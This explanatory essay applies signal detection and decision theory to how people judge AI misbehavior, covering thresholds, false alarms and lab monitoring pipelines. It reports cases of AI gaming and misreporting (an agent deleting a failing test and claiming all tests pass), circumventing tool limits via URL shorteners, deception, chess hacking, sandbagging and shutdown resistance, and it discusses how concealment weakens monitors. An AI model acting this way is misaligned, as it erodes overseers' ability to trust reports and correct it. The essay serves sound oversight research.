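# How the cost of false accusations shapes human judgments of AI misbehavior

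## What overseers of AI decide, and the two ways they can be wrong

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what AI systems do and step in when something goes wrong. Much of this work is judging, from incomplete evidence, whether a system misbehaved. For example, a reviewer at a software company might read the record of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on its own. A programmer had asked the agent to fix a bug and make sure the project's tests pass. The agent changed some code and ran the tests, but one still failed. It then deleted that test, ran the rest, and reported that all tests passed.

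The report was literally true, which makes the case harder to judge. The agent may have removed the test to make unfinished work look finished, which would be deception. It may have mistaken a valid test for a leftover from an older version of the program, which would be an honest error. Or the test may really have been a leftover that any programmer would have deleted. The reviewer can look for clues in the reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion, or check whether the test had anything to do with the bug. But a line such as "this test looks outdated" is consistent with all three explanations, so the reviewer has to decide without being sure which is right.

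### Four outcomes

A person in this position is an overseer, someone who judges whether an AI system misbehaved. Suppose the company's rule counts deception as misbehavior but not honest error, though people dispute where to draw that line. The AI either deceived or made an honest error, and the overseer either judges it to be misbehavior or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The overseer flags the case | The overseer passes it |
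|---|---|---|
| **The AI misbehaved** | Hit | Miss |
| **The AI's conduct was innocent** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Verdicts also differ in strength. A flag marks a case as possible misbehavior that deserves a look. An accusation is a finding that the AI misbehaved, and others may act on it. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior by its own models, an example of what accusations can look like in practice. A wrong flag wastes some of a reviewer's time, while a wrong accusation can lead engineers to retrain a model that was fine.

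How often each outcome in the table occurs depends partly on discrimination (d′), which is how well the overseer can tell misbehavior from innocent conduct. Knowing the code and having a complete record both improve discrimination. The outcomes also depend on the threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before the overseer flags or accuses. An overseer with a high threshold is reluctant to do either. Poor discrimination and a high threshold are easy to confuse, because an overseer who misses a lot of deception may be unable to see it or may see it and want more proof.

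In an invented example, Ada and Ben each read the same 200 records, 100 of which contain misbehavior.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Share of verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 95 | 5 | 35 | 65 | 80% |
| Ben | 65 | 35 | 5 | 95 | 80% |

Both are right 160 times out of 200. They are also equally good at telling guilty records from innocent ones, at least under the usual assumption that the evidence for each group follows a bell curve with the same spread. They differ only in their thresholds, with Ada flagging a record on modest suspicion and Ben waiting for something close to proof. A manager who looked only at accuracy would see no difference between them, but a company that fears missing deception should prefer Ada, and one that lacks the resources to chase false leads should prefer Ben.

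Precision is the share of an overseer's flags that are right, which is 73% for Ada and 93% for Ben. Recall is the share of real cases that the overseer flags, which is 95% for Ada and 65% for Ben.

Half of the records in this example contain misbehavior, which is unrealistic for most AI systems. The share of all cases that are real misbehavior is the base rate, and when it falls, precision falls with it. If each reviewer instead read 10,000 records, 100 of them bad, with the same skill and thresholds, Ada would still catch 95 of the 100, but she would also flag 3,465 innocent records, so fewer than 3% of her flags would be right. Ben would catch 65 and wrongly flag 495, for a precision of about 12%. Ben's accuracy would be about 95%, compared with 65% for Ada, but a third reviewer who passed every record unread would be more accurate than either, at 99%.

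Real base rates can be far lower than one in a hundred. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the AI developer Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did in a session) and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. The search found four models that had reached the open internet, and one incident from January came to light only in August. We can't calculate an exact base rate from a count of models rather than transcripts, but presumably nearly all of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts contained no such incident.

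A formula gives the best threshold from the base rate and the cost ratio, which is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. But no threshold makes up for poor discrimination, because an overseer who can't tell the two kinds of record apart can only trade one error for the other by moving the threshold.

### From radar to AI oversight

These terms come from signal detection theory, which grew out of psychophysics and radar. Psychophysics is the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations. In 1860 Gustav Fechner proposed that the felt heaviness of a weight varies at random from one lift to the next. A person comparing two nearly equal weights will therefore sometimes pick the lighter one as heavier because it actually felt heavier on that lift. In radar, an operator watching a noisy screen had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft, and engineers worked out mathematically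 how a receiver should separate signals from noise when both kinds of mistake have consequences.

In 1954 the psychologists Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied this reasoning to human observers who answer yes or no to one stimulus at a time. This let researchers measure an observer's ability separately from their willingness to say yes. In a memory test, for example, someone who claims to recognize every face will correctly identify all the faces that appeared earlier, but the tester learns nothing about that person's memory. Researchers have since applied the theory to medical tests and criminal verdicts, among many other things.

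In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed using signal detection theory to study what helps or hinders people who oversee AI in detecting errors. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight in high-risk settings, and they argue that detecting errors reliably is crucial for such oversight to reduce risk reliably. The theory splits detection into two parts. Sensitivity is how well people can detect errors (discrimination), and response bias is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive (the threshold). They give examples of features of the task, the AI system and the person that may affect either one.

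Better training or a clearer record may help overseers who cannot see the errors, but it will do little for those who see them and keep quiet because speaking up has bad consequences for them.

Langer and colleagues use "error" for both inaccurate and unfair outputs, but unfair outputs are harder for them to handle. Overseers can, at least in principle, identify an inaccurate classification by comparing it with a known fact. To judge unfairness they need a standard, and until someone chooses one, nobody can say whether a verdict was a hit or a false alarm. The deleted test raises the same difficulty because there is no settled standard for "deception" either.

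Their paper argues for the framework and illustrates it, but includes no experiment to show that real overseers behave as the theory describes. It also deals with faulty outputs, and misconduct by an agent is a harder case. The basic theory treats noise as random, but an agent that hides its misconduct biases the evidence toward innocence. The overseer may then get worse at telling misconduct from innocent behavior without noticing.

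### What counts as a false alarm in each kind of work

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. It distinguishes real-time from systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or halts single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people study the system's behavior in aggregate and may retrain or redesign it, as when a designer watches the same reporting system for gradual decline. A compliance layer enforces laws and contracts.

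Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By this measure, false alarms are easy to overlook, because stopping an innocent action rarely causes visible harm. They are harder to overlook in the most demanding form of oversight the paper describes, called synergy, in which people intervene on faulty outputs and leave a well-functioning system alone, so that oversight also reduces the risks introduced by human intervention itself.

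The simplest job in overseeing AI agents is approving an action. A coding agent asks its user for permission to run a command, and the user says yes or no. A false alarm here means refusing a harmless step, which immediately delays the user. Even asking causes delay. Anthropic reports that sessions of its model Claude consist of around 80% idle waiting for human input, a figure quoted in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior.

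Human reviewers judge flagged activity after the agent has acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies use separate models, called monitors, to read the transcripts of agents that work inside the company and flag suspicious activity. Reviewers then decide whether the activity is concerning and choose a response. Either step can produce a false alarm. If a monitor flags an innocent transcript, a reviewer loses a few minutes. If the reviewer then confirms the flag, colleagues may halt legitimate work and start an investigation. A miss gives an agent that is still running more time to act. Pistillo and colleagues report that in one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that, yet the run ended only 2.5 hours later. Part of such a delay may come from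 reviewers making sure the problem is real.

An auditor judges a whole model, or its conduct across many cases. Anthropic made such an assessment after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations and named biased reasoning as one of two recurring problems. It also signed an agreement with the evaluation group METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. A false alarm here means declaring a sound model misaligned, which may delay its release or lead to needless retraining. Pistillo and colleagues point out that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

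Red teamers deliberately attack a system to find its failures before someone else does, and they report what they find. Their false alarms are reports of behavior that isn't a real failure, for example because it never recurs or because the test instructions more or less prompted it. The developer's staff waste time trying to reproduce it, and they may be less receptive to the reporter's next report. Red teamers can also target monitors. Apollo Research planted failures of varying severity in real agent records to measure what automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI would miss.

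### How much people read

People read very little of what AI agents do. Pistillo and colleagues combined figures from two Anthropic documents and found that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the weekly total must be between 50 and 100 million, and people read at most about one in a million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

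One of the two documents is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Wheatley (2026) covered in September in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic's document lists three things the public should be able to track: the oversight of agents, the share of AI research that AI performs, and the allocation of computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these numbers from inside the company. The figure of about 50 comes from the other document, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. People see those transcripts only after automated filtering and AI-written summaries have narrowed them down.

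Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's March 2026 reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' records were escalated for review. This share can't be ranked against Anthropic's much smaller one, because OpenAI's figure counts records escalated and Anthropic's counts records read. OpenAI's arrangements may also have changed since then. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which OpenAI published in late October, lists four automated layers that come before any human response. In order, they are probes on a model's internal activity, a model that reviews, an agent that investigates and a further automated investigation.

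So human overseers see only what automated filters pass on to them. At Anthropic, some 99,950 flags a week never reach a person. Any real misbehavior among them is a miss for the system as a whole, however carefully people read the 50 that do reach them. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the sort of harm a misaligned model might do, but not how many of these get through the later filters to a reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees had independently flagged. GovAI rightly gives this little weight, since employees may be catching only the obvious cases.

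Even less is public about the reviewers' own verdicts. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review flags. Anthropic acknowledges it did not evaluate its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Both proposals for measuring performance use cases where the correct answer is known in advance. GovAI wants companies to report what share of the synthetic attacks sent to reviewers get escalated. Pistillo and colleagues want the share of planted flaws that both monitors and people miss.

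Either number would be useful, but both cover only the top row of the four-outcome table, so a reviewer who escalated every record would score perfectly on them. Pistillo and colleagues also propose measuring how long people take to review and fix a flagged problem. That delay would probably grow if reviewers investigated everything, but it is an indirect sign at best. To learn where reviewers' thresholds lie, a company would also have to plant innocent records that look suspicious and count how many the reviewers escalate.

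## Calculating where the threshold should lie

Measuring a reviewer's threshold is of little use unless the company knows where the threshold should be. Decision theory gives a short formula for calculating it, but the numbers that go into the formula are hard to find.

### The probability at which to accuse

Suppose an overseer has read everything available about a case and puts the probability that the AI misbehaved at q. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, both in the same unit, such as dollars or hours of work, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. An overseer who accuses loses only if the AI was innocent, so the expected cost of accusing is (1 − q) × C_FA. An overseer who passes the case loses only if the AI did misbehave, so the expected cost of passing is q × C_M. Accusing is cheaper when the first amount is smaller than the second, which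 rearranges to

q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

The threshold depends only on how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. If the two are equally bad, the overseer should accuse whenever misbehavior is more likely than not. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives this example for criminal trials. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 0.01.

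The same formula covers flags and accusations, but the costs differ. A cost ratio of 1:100, which puts the threshold at about 1%, is more plausible for a flag that takes ten minutes of a colleague's time than for an announcement that a model deceived its users. Nobody should make that announcement on a 1% suspicion, and the formula would seldom support doing so, because a wrong announcement does a lot of harm.

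Correct decisions often have downsides too, so *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) assigns a value to each of the four outcomes. C_FA is then the value of a correct rejection minus the value of a false alarm, and C_M is the value of a hit minus the value of a miss. If dealing with a confirmed case takes three engineers a week, a hit is worth less, so C_M shrinks and the threshold rises.

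### Weighing the evidence

An overseer usually has to work out q from two things, the base rate p and the evidence in the case. Bayes' theorem combines them, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite:

q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × LR

LR, the likelihood ratio, is how often this evidence turns up when the AI has misbehaved, divided by how often it turns up when the AI is innocent. Kaplow (2013) stresses in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* that only the ratio matters. A clue that appears in 1 in 100 guilty cases and 1 in 1,000 innocent ones has a likelihood ratio of 10, which is fairly strong evidence of guilt. A clue that appears in 1 in 5 guilty cases and 4 in 5 innocent ones has a ratio of 0.25 and points toward innocence, even though it appears in far more guilty cases than the first clue does.

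The base rate can matter as much as the evidence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defendant's blood matches blood from a crime scene, and 5% of unrelated people would match by coincidence. If the probability that the defendant was the source was 1% before the test, the match raises it to about 17%, not to the 95% that the coincidence rate might suggest. That would be enough to act on if a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, since the threshold would then be 9%, but not if the two errors were equally bad.

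Combining the two formulas gives a rule stated in terms of the evidence itself. The overseer should accuse when

LR > β, where β = [(1 − p) / p] × [C_FA / C_M]

The first bracket is the odds of innocence before anyone looks at the evidence, and the second is the cost ratio. β is larger when misbehavior is rare and smaller when misses are more harmful. Kaplow gives a medical example in which the cost ratio outweighs the odds. The odds are 4 to 1 that a patient is healthy, and the test result is uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of 1. But treating a healthy patient does only a hundredth as much harm as treating a sick one does good, so β is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 and the doctor should treat. In the opposite case, guilt is 80% likely at the start, but acting wrongly does 100 times as much harm as acting rightly does good. β is then 25, so even evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 is well below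 the threshold.

### A cutoff on the evidence scale

To predict how many hits and false alarms a threshold will produce, we also need to know how the evidence varies between cases. The simplest version of signal detection theory gives each record a score x for how suspicious it looks. Scores for innocent records follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for records of misbehavior follow a curve of the same shape with an average of d′, so d′ measures discrimination as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

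With these curves, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at score x is d′x − d′²/2, which rises steadily as x rises. Setting it equal to ln(β), the natural logarithm of β, and solving for x gives the best cutoff:

x* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

The overseer accuses when a record scores above x*. The first term is the midpoint between the two averages, where a record is equally typical of guilt and innocence. The second term raises the cutoff when β is above 1 and lowers it when β is below 1. Douer and Meyer measure from the midpoint, so their version has only the second term. Because that term has d′ in the denominator, a given β moves the cutoff less when the overseer discriminates well.

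### A worked example

With a base rate of 1%, a d′ of 2 and a cost ratio of 1:100, the odds of innocence are 99 to 1, so β = 99 × 1/100 = 0.99, and its logarithm is about −0.01. The cutoff is 2/2 − 0.01/2, or about 1.0. This is almost exactly midway between the innocent and guilty averages, because the odds of innocence and the cost ratio nearly cancel out. Each average is about one standard deviation from the cutoff, so the overseer catches 84% of misbehavior and wrongly flags 16% of innocent records.

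If the same overseer treats a miss as only ten times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps because false alarms annoy colleagues and misses are rarely discovered, β rises to 9.9, its logarithm to 2.29, and the cutoff to about 2.15.

| | Acting on 1:100 | Acting on 1:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 1.0 | 2.15 |
| Hit rate | 84% | 44% |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 1.6% |
| Hits in 10,000 cases | 84 | 44 |
| Misses | 16 | 56 |
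| False alarms | 1,583 | 158 |
| Precision | 5% | 22% |
| Total cost if a miss really costs 100 | about 3,200 | about 5,700 |
| Total cost if a miss really costs 10 | about 1,700 | about 700 |

The total costs are in units of one false alarm. Detection falls by nearly half from the first column to the second, although the overseer is just as able to tell misbehavior from innocent behavior. If the organization's true cost ratio is 1:100, the stricter cutoff has a total cost about 80% higher than the lenient one, which is correct in that case. If the true ratio is 1:10, the stricter cutoff is correct, and the lenient one has more than twice its total cost.

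People can misplace their threshold even when they know the costs. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) note in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that participants in experiments do not easily adapt to the payoffs they face, though an employer could in principle use payments to correct a misplaced threshold.

### Why precision is a poor guide

A precision of 5% is acceptable here, even though 19 of every 20 flags are wrong, because the 19 false alarms cause a total loss of 19 units and the one hit avoids a loss of 100. The extra flags from the lenient cutoff are also worth having, although their precision is below 3%. Compared with the strict cutoff, the lenient one adds about 1,425 false alarms, which lose 1,425 units, and 40 hits, which save roughly 4,000.

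Precision is an average over all the flags, but the right threshold depends on the weakest flag. At a cutoff of 1.0, a record that only just qualifies has about a 1% chance of being real misbehavior, which is the break-even point for a cost ratio of 1:100. Stronger records raise the average to 5%. The size of this increase depends on the overseer's discrimination. With the same cost ratio and base rate, an overseer using the best possible cutoff has a precision of about 2% if their d′ is 1 and about 12% if it is 3. All three overseers have well-placed thresholds, but the one in the table with 22% precision has a badly placed threshold if the true cost ratio is 1:100.

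Very low precision, below C_FA / (C_FA + C_M), means that the flags as a whole do more harm than good. If precision is above that level, a manager also needs to know the costs and how much misbehavior the overseer missed to judge the threshold.

### Investigating before deciding

Besides accusing or dismissing, overseers can usually read the rest of the transcript or run the task again. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) works out the medical version of this problem, in which two threshold probabilities determine whether a doctor should withhold treatment, order a test, or treat without testing.

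Let k be the cost of an investigation, and assume first that it always finds the truth. Dismissing a case still costs q × C_M on average and accusing still costs (1 − q) × C_FA, while investigating costs k whatever q is. So investigating is better than dismissing when

q > k / C_M

and accusing outright is better than investigating when

q > 1 − k / C_FA

Suppose a false alarm does 10 units of harm and a miss does 100. Without the option to investigate, the single threshold is 9.1%. With that option, there are two thresholds, which depend on k as follows.

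| Cost of investigating | Dismiss below | Accuse above |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 95% |

Lowering the investigation cost k widens the middle band at both ends. When k reaches 9.1, the band closes and investigating is never worthwhile. The table also shows why a company can sensibly be quick to flag and slow to accuse. When investigating costs little, a 2% suspicion is enough to justify it, while even an 80% suspicion isn't enough for an accusation.

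Real investigations make mistakes. Let h be the share of guilty cases that an investigation confirms and f the share of innocent cases that it wrongly confirms. If the overseer follows its result, the lower cutoff becomes

(k + f × C_FA) / (h × C_M + f × C_FA)

and the upper one becomes

[(1 − f) × C_FA − k] / [(1 − f) × C_FA + (1 − h) × C_M]

If an investigation costs 1, confirms 90% of guilty cases and wrongly confirms 5% of innocent ones, investigating is the best choice when the probability of guilt is between 1.7% and 44%. The upper cutoff falls by half because the investigation would clear one in ten guilty cases, at a cost of 100 each. Above that cutoff, the overseer does better to accuse without investigating than to risk clearing a guilty case.

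These formulas treat the investigation's result as a plain yes or no, but most investigations give a graded answer. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that ignoring this difference leads doctors to test too little. A doctor who was already suspicious can act on a weaker test result than one who wasn't, and that flexibility makes the test more valuable. The same should hold for a reviewer reading an investigator's report, so the band from 1.7% to 44% is probably somewhat too narrow.

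A machine can use a similar rule for its own decisions. *CATWAY* (2026) applies a three-way model to a robot that uses a language model's confidence to decide whether to execute, ask about or refuse an instruction. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 2 for asking about it, a difference of 18. If the instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot executes it only when "clear" is more than 18 times as likely as "unsafe", which means a probability above about 95%.

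The cost of investigating also differs from case to case. Kaplow points out that one lawsuit may require a single document and another an exhaustive search of a large organization's files, so it can be right to pursue a case with weaker evidence and drop one with stronger evidence. In the example above, a 3% suspicion that costs 1 to check deserves an investigation, but an 8% suspicion that costs 8.5 doesn't. This cost includes reviewers' time. When people can read only a few of the flagged transcripts, reading one means leaving another unread, so k should include the value of what the unread one might have revealed.

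### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation requires known costs, but few companies could say, even to within a factor of ten, what it would cost them to miss a deceptive coding agent. An overseer who is unsure of the cost can still use the rule by putting in the average cost. Averaging the best cutoffs for each possible cost gives the wrong answer. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss is equally likely to cost 10 or 190, which averages 100. In the worked example, the best cutoffs for the two extremes are 2.15 and 0.67. Their average is 1.41, but the best cutoff for the average cost is still 1.0. Lynn and colleagues found the same unevenness in an example about cycling to work when it might rain, where raising and lowering the cost of one error equally did not move the best cutoff equally.

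Costs may also depend on the strength of the evidence. A wrong accusation made on thin evidence might hurt an overseer's credibility more than one that looked solid at the time. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued that this dependence could produce more than one threshold. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) shows that there is still only one threshold if, as guilt becomes more likely, the cost of a wrong conviction falls linearly and the cost of a wrong acquittal rises linearly.

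An error in the base rate moves the cutoff as far as an equal error in the cost ratio, since β multiplies the two together. A tenfold error in either moves it by 2.3/d′, or 1.15 when d′ is 2. This is a serious problem for AI oversight because a new version of a model may misbehave much more or less often than the last one, and overseers may not notice their error. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) discusses systems that judge people, such as software that looks for welfare fraud. If officials believe that many claimants cheat, a high rejection rate looks to them like proof that the software works. The same could happen to people judging AI. Suppose a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, and an overseer thinks 10% of cases are bad when 1% are. With a d′ of 2, that overseer will accuse in about 18% of cases instead of 2%, and the many accusations will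 seem to confirm the belief unless somebody checks them.

The single score x can in principle combine the agent's reasoning, its commands and its final report, because Kaplow uses one likelihood ratio to sum up the whole collection of evidence. The assumption that both bell curves have the same spread is harder to defend, since real data often depart from it, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. If misbehavior varies more than innocent conduct, very low scores can point to guilt as well as very high ones. For example, an agent that covers its tracks might leave a cleaner record than any honest agent, and a single cutoff would pass it.

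Combining evidence is also risky when the pieces aren't independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles. A mathematician multiplied the frequencies of six features of the robbers, including a beard and a mustache, and got 1 in 12 million for all six together. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction, partly because men with beards often have mustaches too. In Britain, a pediatrician squared the chance of one sudden infant death to get 1 in 73 million for two in the same family. That figure helped convict Sally Clark of murder, but an appeal court later overturned the verdict. An overseer makes the same mistake by counting alarms from two monitors as independent evidence when both run on similar models and react to the same odd phrase.

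Cases can also depend on one another, because thousands of copies of a model may be running at once with the same tendencies. One confirmed deception should therefore raise the base rate that overseers use for the other copies. A miss in one session also leaves the tendency in place in the other copies, so C_M should be larger than the harm done in that session.

### Standards of proof

Courts have long used standards of proof to decide on uncertain evidence. Many scholars read each standard as a probability of guilt that the evidence must exceed, and the first formula converts that probability into a cost ratio. The law doesn't set probabilities for the two stricter standards, so the ones below are Kaplow's illustrations.

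| Standard | Probability of guilt | Cost ratio it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence (most civil cases) | over 50% | 1:1 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | over 75% | 3:1 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt (criminal cases) | over 90% or 95% | 9:1 or 19:1 |

The criminal standard treats a false alarm as worse than a miss, and the worked example assumes the opposite. An overseer who applies the criminal standard when screening AI transcripts will therefore miss a lot of misbehavior. With a 90% standard, a 1% base rate and a d′ of 2, the cutoff would be about 4.4, and the overseer would catch fewer than one in a hundred cases of misbehavior.

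The best-known statement of the criminal standard is William Blackstone's remark of 1769 that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. DeKay notes that many writers have taken this to mean that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91% sure, since 10/11 is about 0.91. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (2026) reports a similar argument for a standard somewhere between 90% and 99%. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, Pi, Parisi and Luppi collect ratios like Blackstone's from American courts and urge judges to give jurors a precise percentage calculated from them.

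DeKay objects that a 91% standard doesn't produce ten wrong acquittals for each wrong conviction. The ratio of errors depends on how well juries can tell the guilty from the innocent and on how many defendants are guilty. In the model above, with a d′ of 2 and a 91% standard, about 36 guilty people go free for each innocent person convicted if half of all defendants are guilty. If 99% are guilty, the figure is about 3. If 99.9% are guilty, the court convicts nearly two innocent people for every guilty one it frees. Blackstone's ratio yields a 91% standard if it means that a wrong conviction is ten times as bad as a wrong acquittal, but not if it means that there should be ten wrong acquittals for each wrong conviction. DeKay thinks probability thresholds are sound and the mistake is aiming for a fixed ratio of errors. An AI company that told its reviewers to aim for "ten misses per false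 accusation" would have the same problem, because the threshold needed to hit that target would change whenever the base rate did.

Courts also hesitate to rely on base rates alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard and there is no evidence about who stood aside. Any one prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people feel that a court shouldn't convict on that basis. The formula doesn't account for this feeling. That seems acceptable when an overseer is deciding whether to halt 100 runs of a model, 99 of which have gone wrong, but less acceptable for a published finding about one particular run, which readers will expect to rest on evidence from that run.

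Kaplow raises a different objection, which is that standards of proof ignore how people respond to them. The formula for β suits decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a power plant, where the shares of harmful and harmless cases are given. But much of the law exists to discourage harmful acts before anyone commits them. Lowering the bar for punishment then has two effects. It deters some harmful acts, and it frightens some people away from harmless ones, which Kaplow calls chilling. The best rule becomes

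LR > (Chilled × Loss) / (Deterred × Gain)

Deterred is the number of harmful acts people give up as punishment becomes more likely, and Chilled is the number of harmless acts they give up. Gain is the benefit of preventing one harmful act, and Loss is the value of one harmless act that doesn't happen. The threshold no longer depends on the base rate of harmful acts. If a rise in the chance of punishment discouraged five times as many harmless acts as harmful ones, but each harmful act did 100 times as much damage as a harmless one did good, the threshold would be 5 × 1/100 = 0.05.

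The right version for AI oversight depends on what happens after the verdict. A user who approves or refuses one command is in the position of the licensing agency, so the base rate belongs in the calculation. If a developer uses overseers' verdicts to train the next model, the verdicts also change how that model behaves. False accusations may then make the model avoid harmless actions, such as deleting outdated tests. Correct accusations may make it deceive less or hide deception better, and better hiding would lower d′.

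## False accusations against AI systems and who pays for them

The threshold formula assumes that each case is either misbehavior or innocent conduct, so someone could eventually establish whether an accusation was false. This is often hard to establish with AI systems, because people can agree on everything an agent did and still disagree about whether it misbehaved.

### Three claims in one accusation

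Someone who says "the agent deceived its user" is claiming that the agent did a particular thing, that doing it broke a rule, and that the agent did it knowingly. Reviewers can usually settle the first claim from a log of commands. For the second, they need to know what the user asked for and what the developer's policy allows. The third is the hardest to settle because they have to infer what the agent knew, mostly from the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

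The agent in the opening example certainly deleted a test. If it mistook a valid test for a leftover, it deceived nobody. The accusation is then a false alarm at a company whose rule covers only deception, even though the reviewer described the deletion correctly. But the same deletion is misbehavior, whatever the agent knew, if the company forbids agents to delete any test without asking.

Sometimes the record contains direct evidence that an agent knew what its report left out. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a set of tests. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then told the user that the tests were converted. It may still not have meant to mislead anyone. In the same passage, it judged that most of the core functionality was intact, so it may have considered the missing test too minor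 to mention.

In other cases, it is unclear what kind of rule the AI broke, if any. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which its model Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. The act is clear, and Claude presumably had some grasp of the limits. But a limit can be a prohibition or just a technical restriction that nobody thought much about, and getting around a prohibition is much worse.

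### Disputed evidence of scheming

Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, so an accusation of scheming depends heavily on what the model knew. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared research on scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers watched their animals, wrote down the most impressive signs and interpreted them as language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between a chimp named Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting him. Nobody had ruled out that the animals signed more or less at random until they got food or tickles.

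Summerfield and colleagues find the same weaknesses in scheming research, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and language that assumes intentions. Some of their examples cast doubt on whether the model misbehaved at all. One study counted how often models "hacked" chess games against a strong program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, and an unexpected move may just be a bad one. In another well-known example, GPT-4 posed as a blind person while trying to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. People retelling the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

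In other examples, it is unclear whether the model broke any rule. "Sandbagging" means deliberately performing below one's ability, and in one study models did this after the researchers instructed them to give wrong answers, as any model that follows instructions would. A model instructed to answer as many questions as possible and also to shut down has to neglect one of the two instructions. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to a model that is instructed to recommend one dessert and given information that another is better, which nobody would call dangerous for wavering.

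Another study reported "spontaneous deception" by a model that played an assistant at an electric vehicle company. The model wrote favorable comments about the company's research on request, and didn't mention doing so when asked about unethical requests in an audit. It may not have interpreted the request as unethical.

None of this shows that the accusations are false. Summerfield and colleagues say the methods are too weak for strong claims either way, and they want better research because they take the risk seriously. The dessert comparison shows that wavering is poor evidence of a wish to survive, but someone who relies on a shutdown command still needs to know how often it fails, including when the cause is confusion.

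### Did the models resist shutdown?

One of these disputes led to a direct test. Palisade Research had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a series of math problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a rerun of the experiment, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model requested problems one at a time by running a command. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the machine down, which would prevent the model from submitting its answers. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request immediately, and they did 1,000 runs of each version.

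| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown message may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Statement that complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, plus a notice that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the model submits its answers | 100% |

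The clearer instructions also ended the resistance in two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. Google DeepMind concludes that the experiment gives little evidence of a drive for self-preservation and points to accidents caused by ambiguous instructions.

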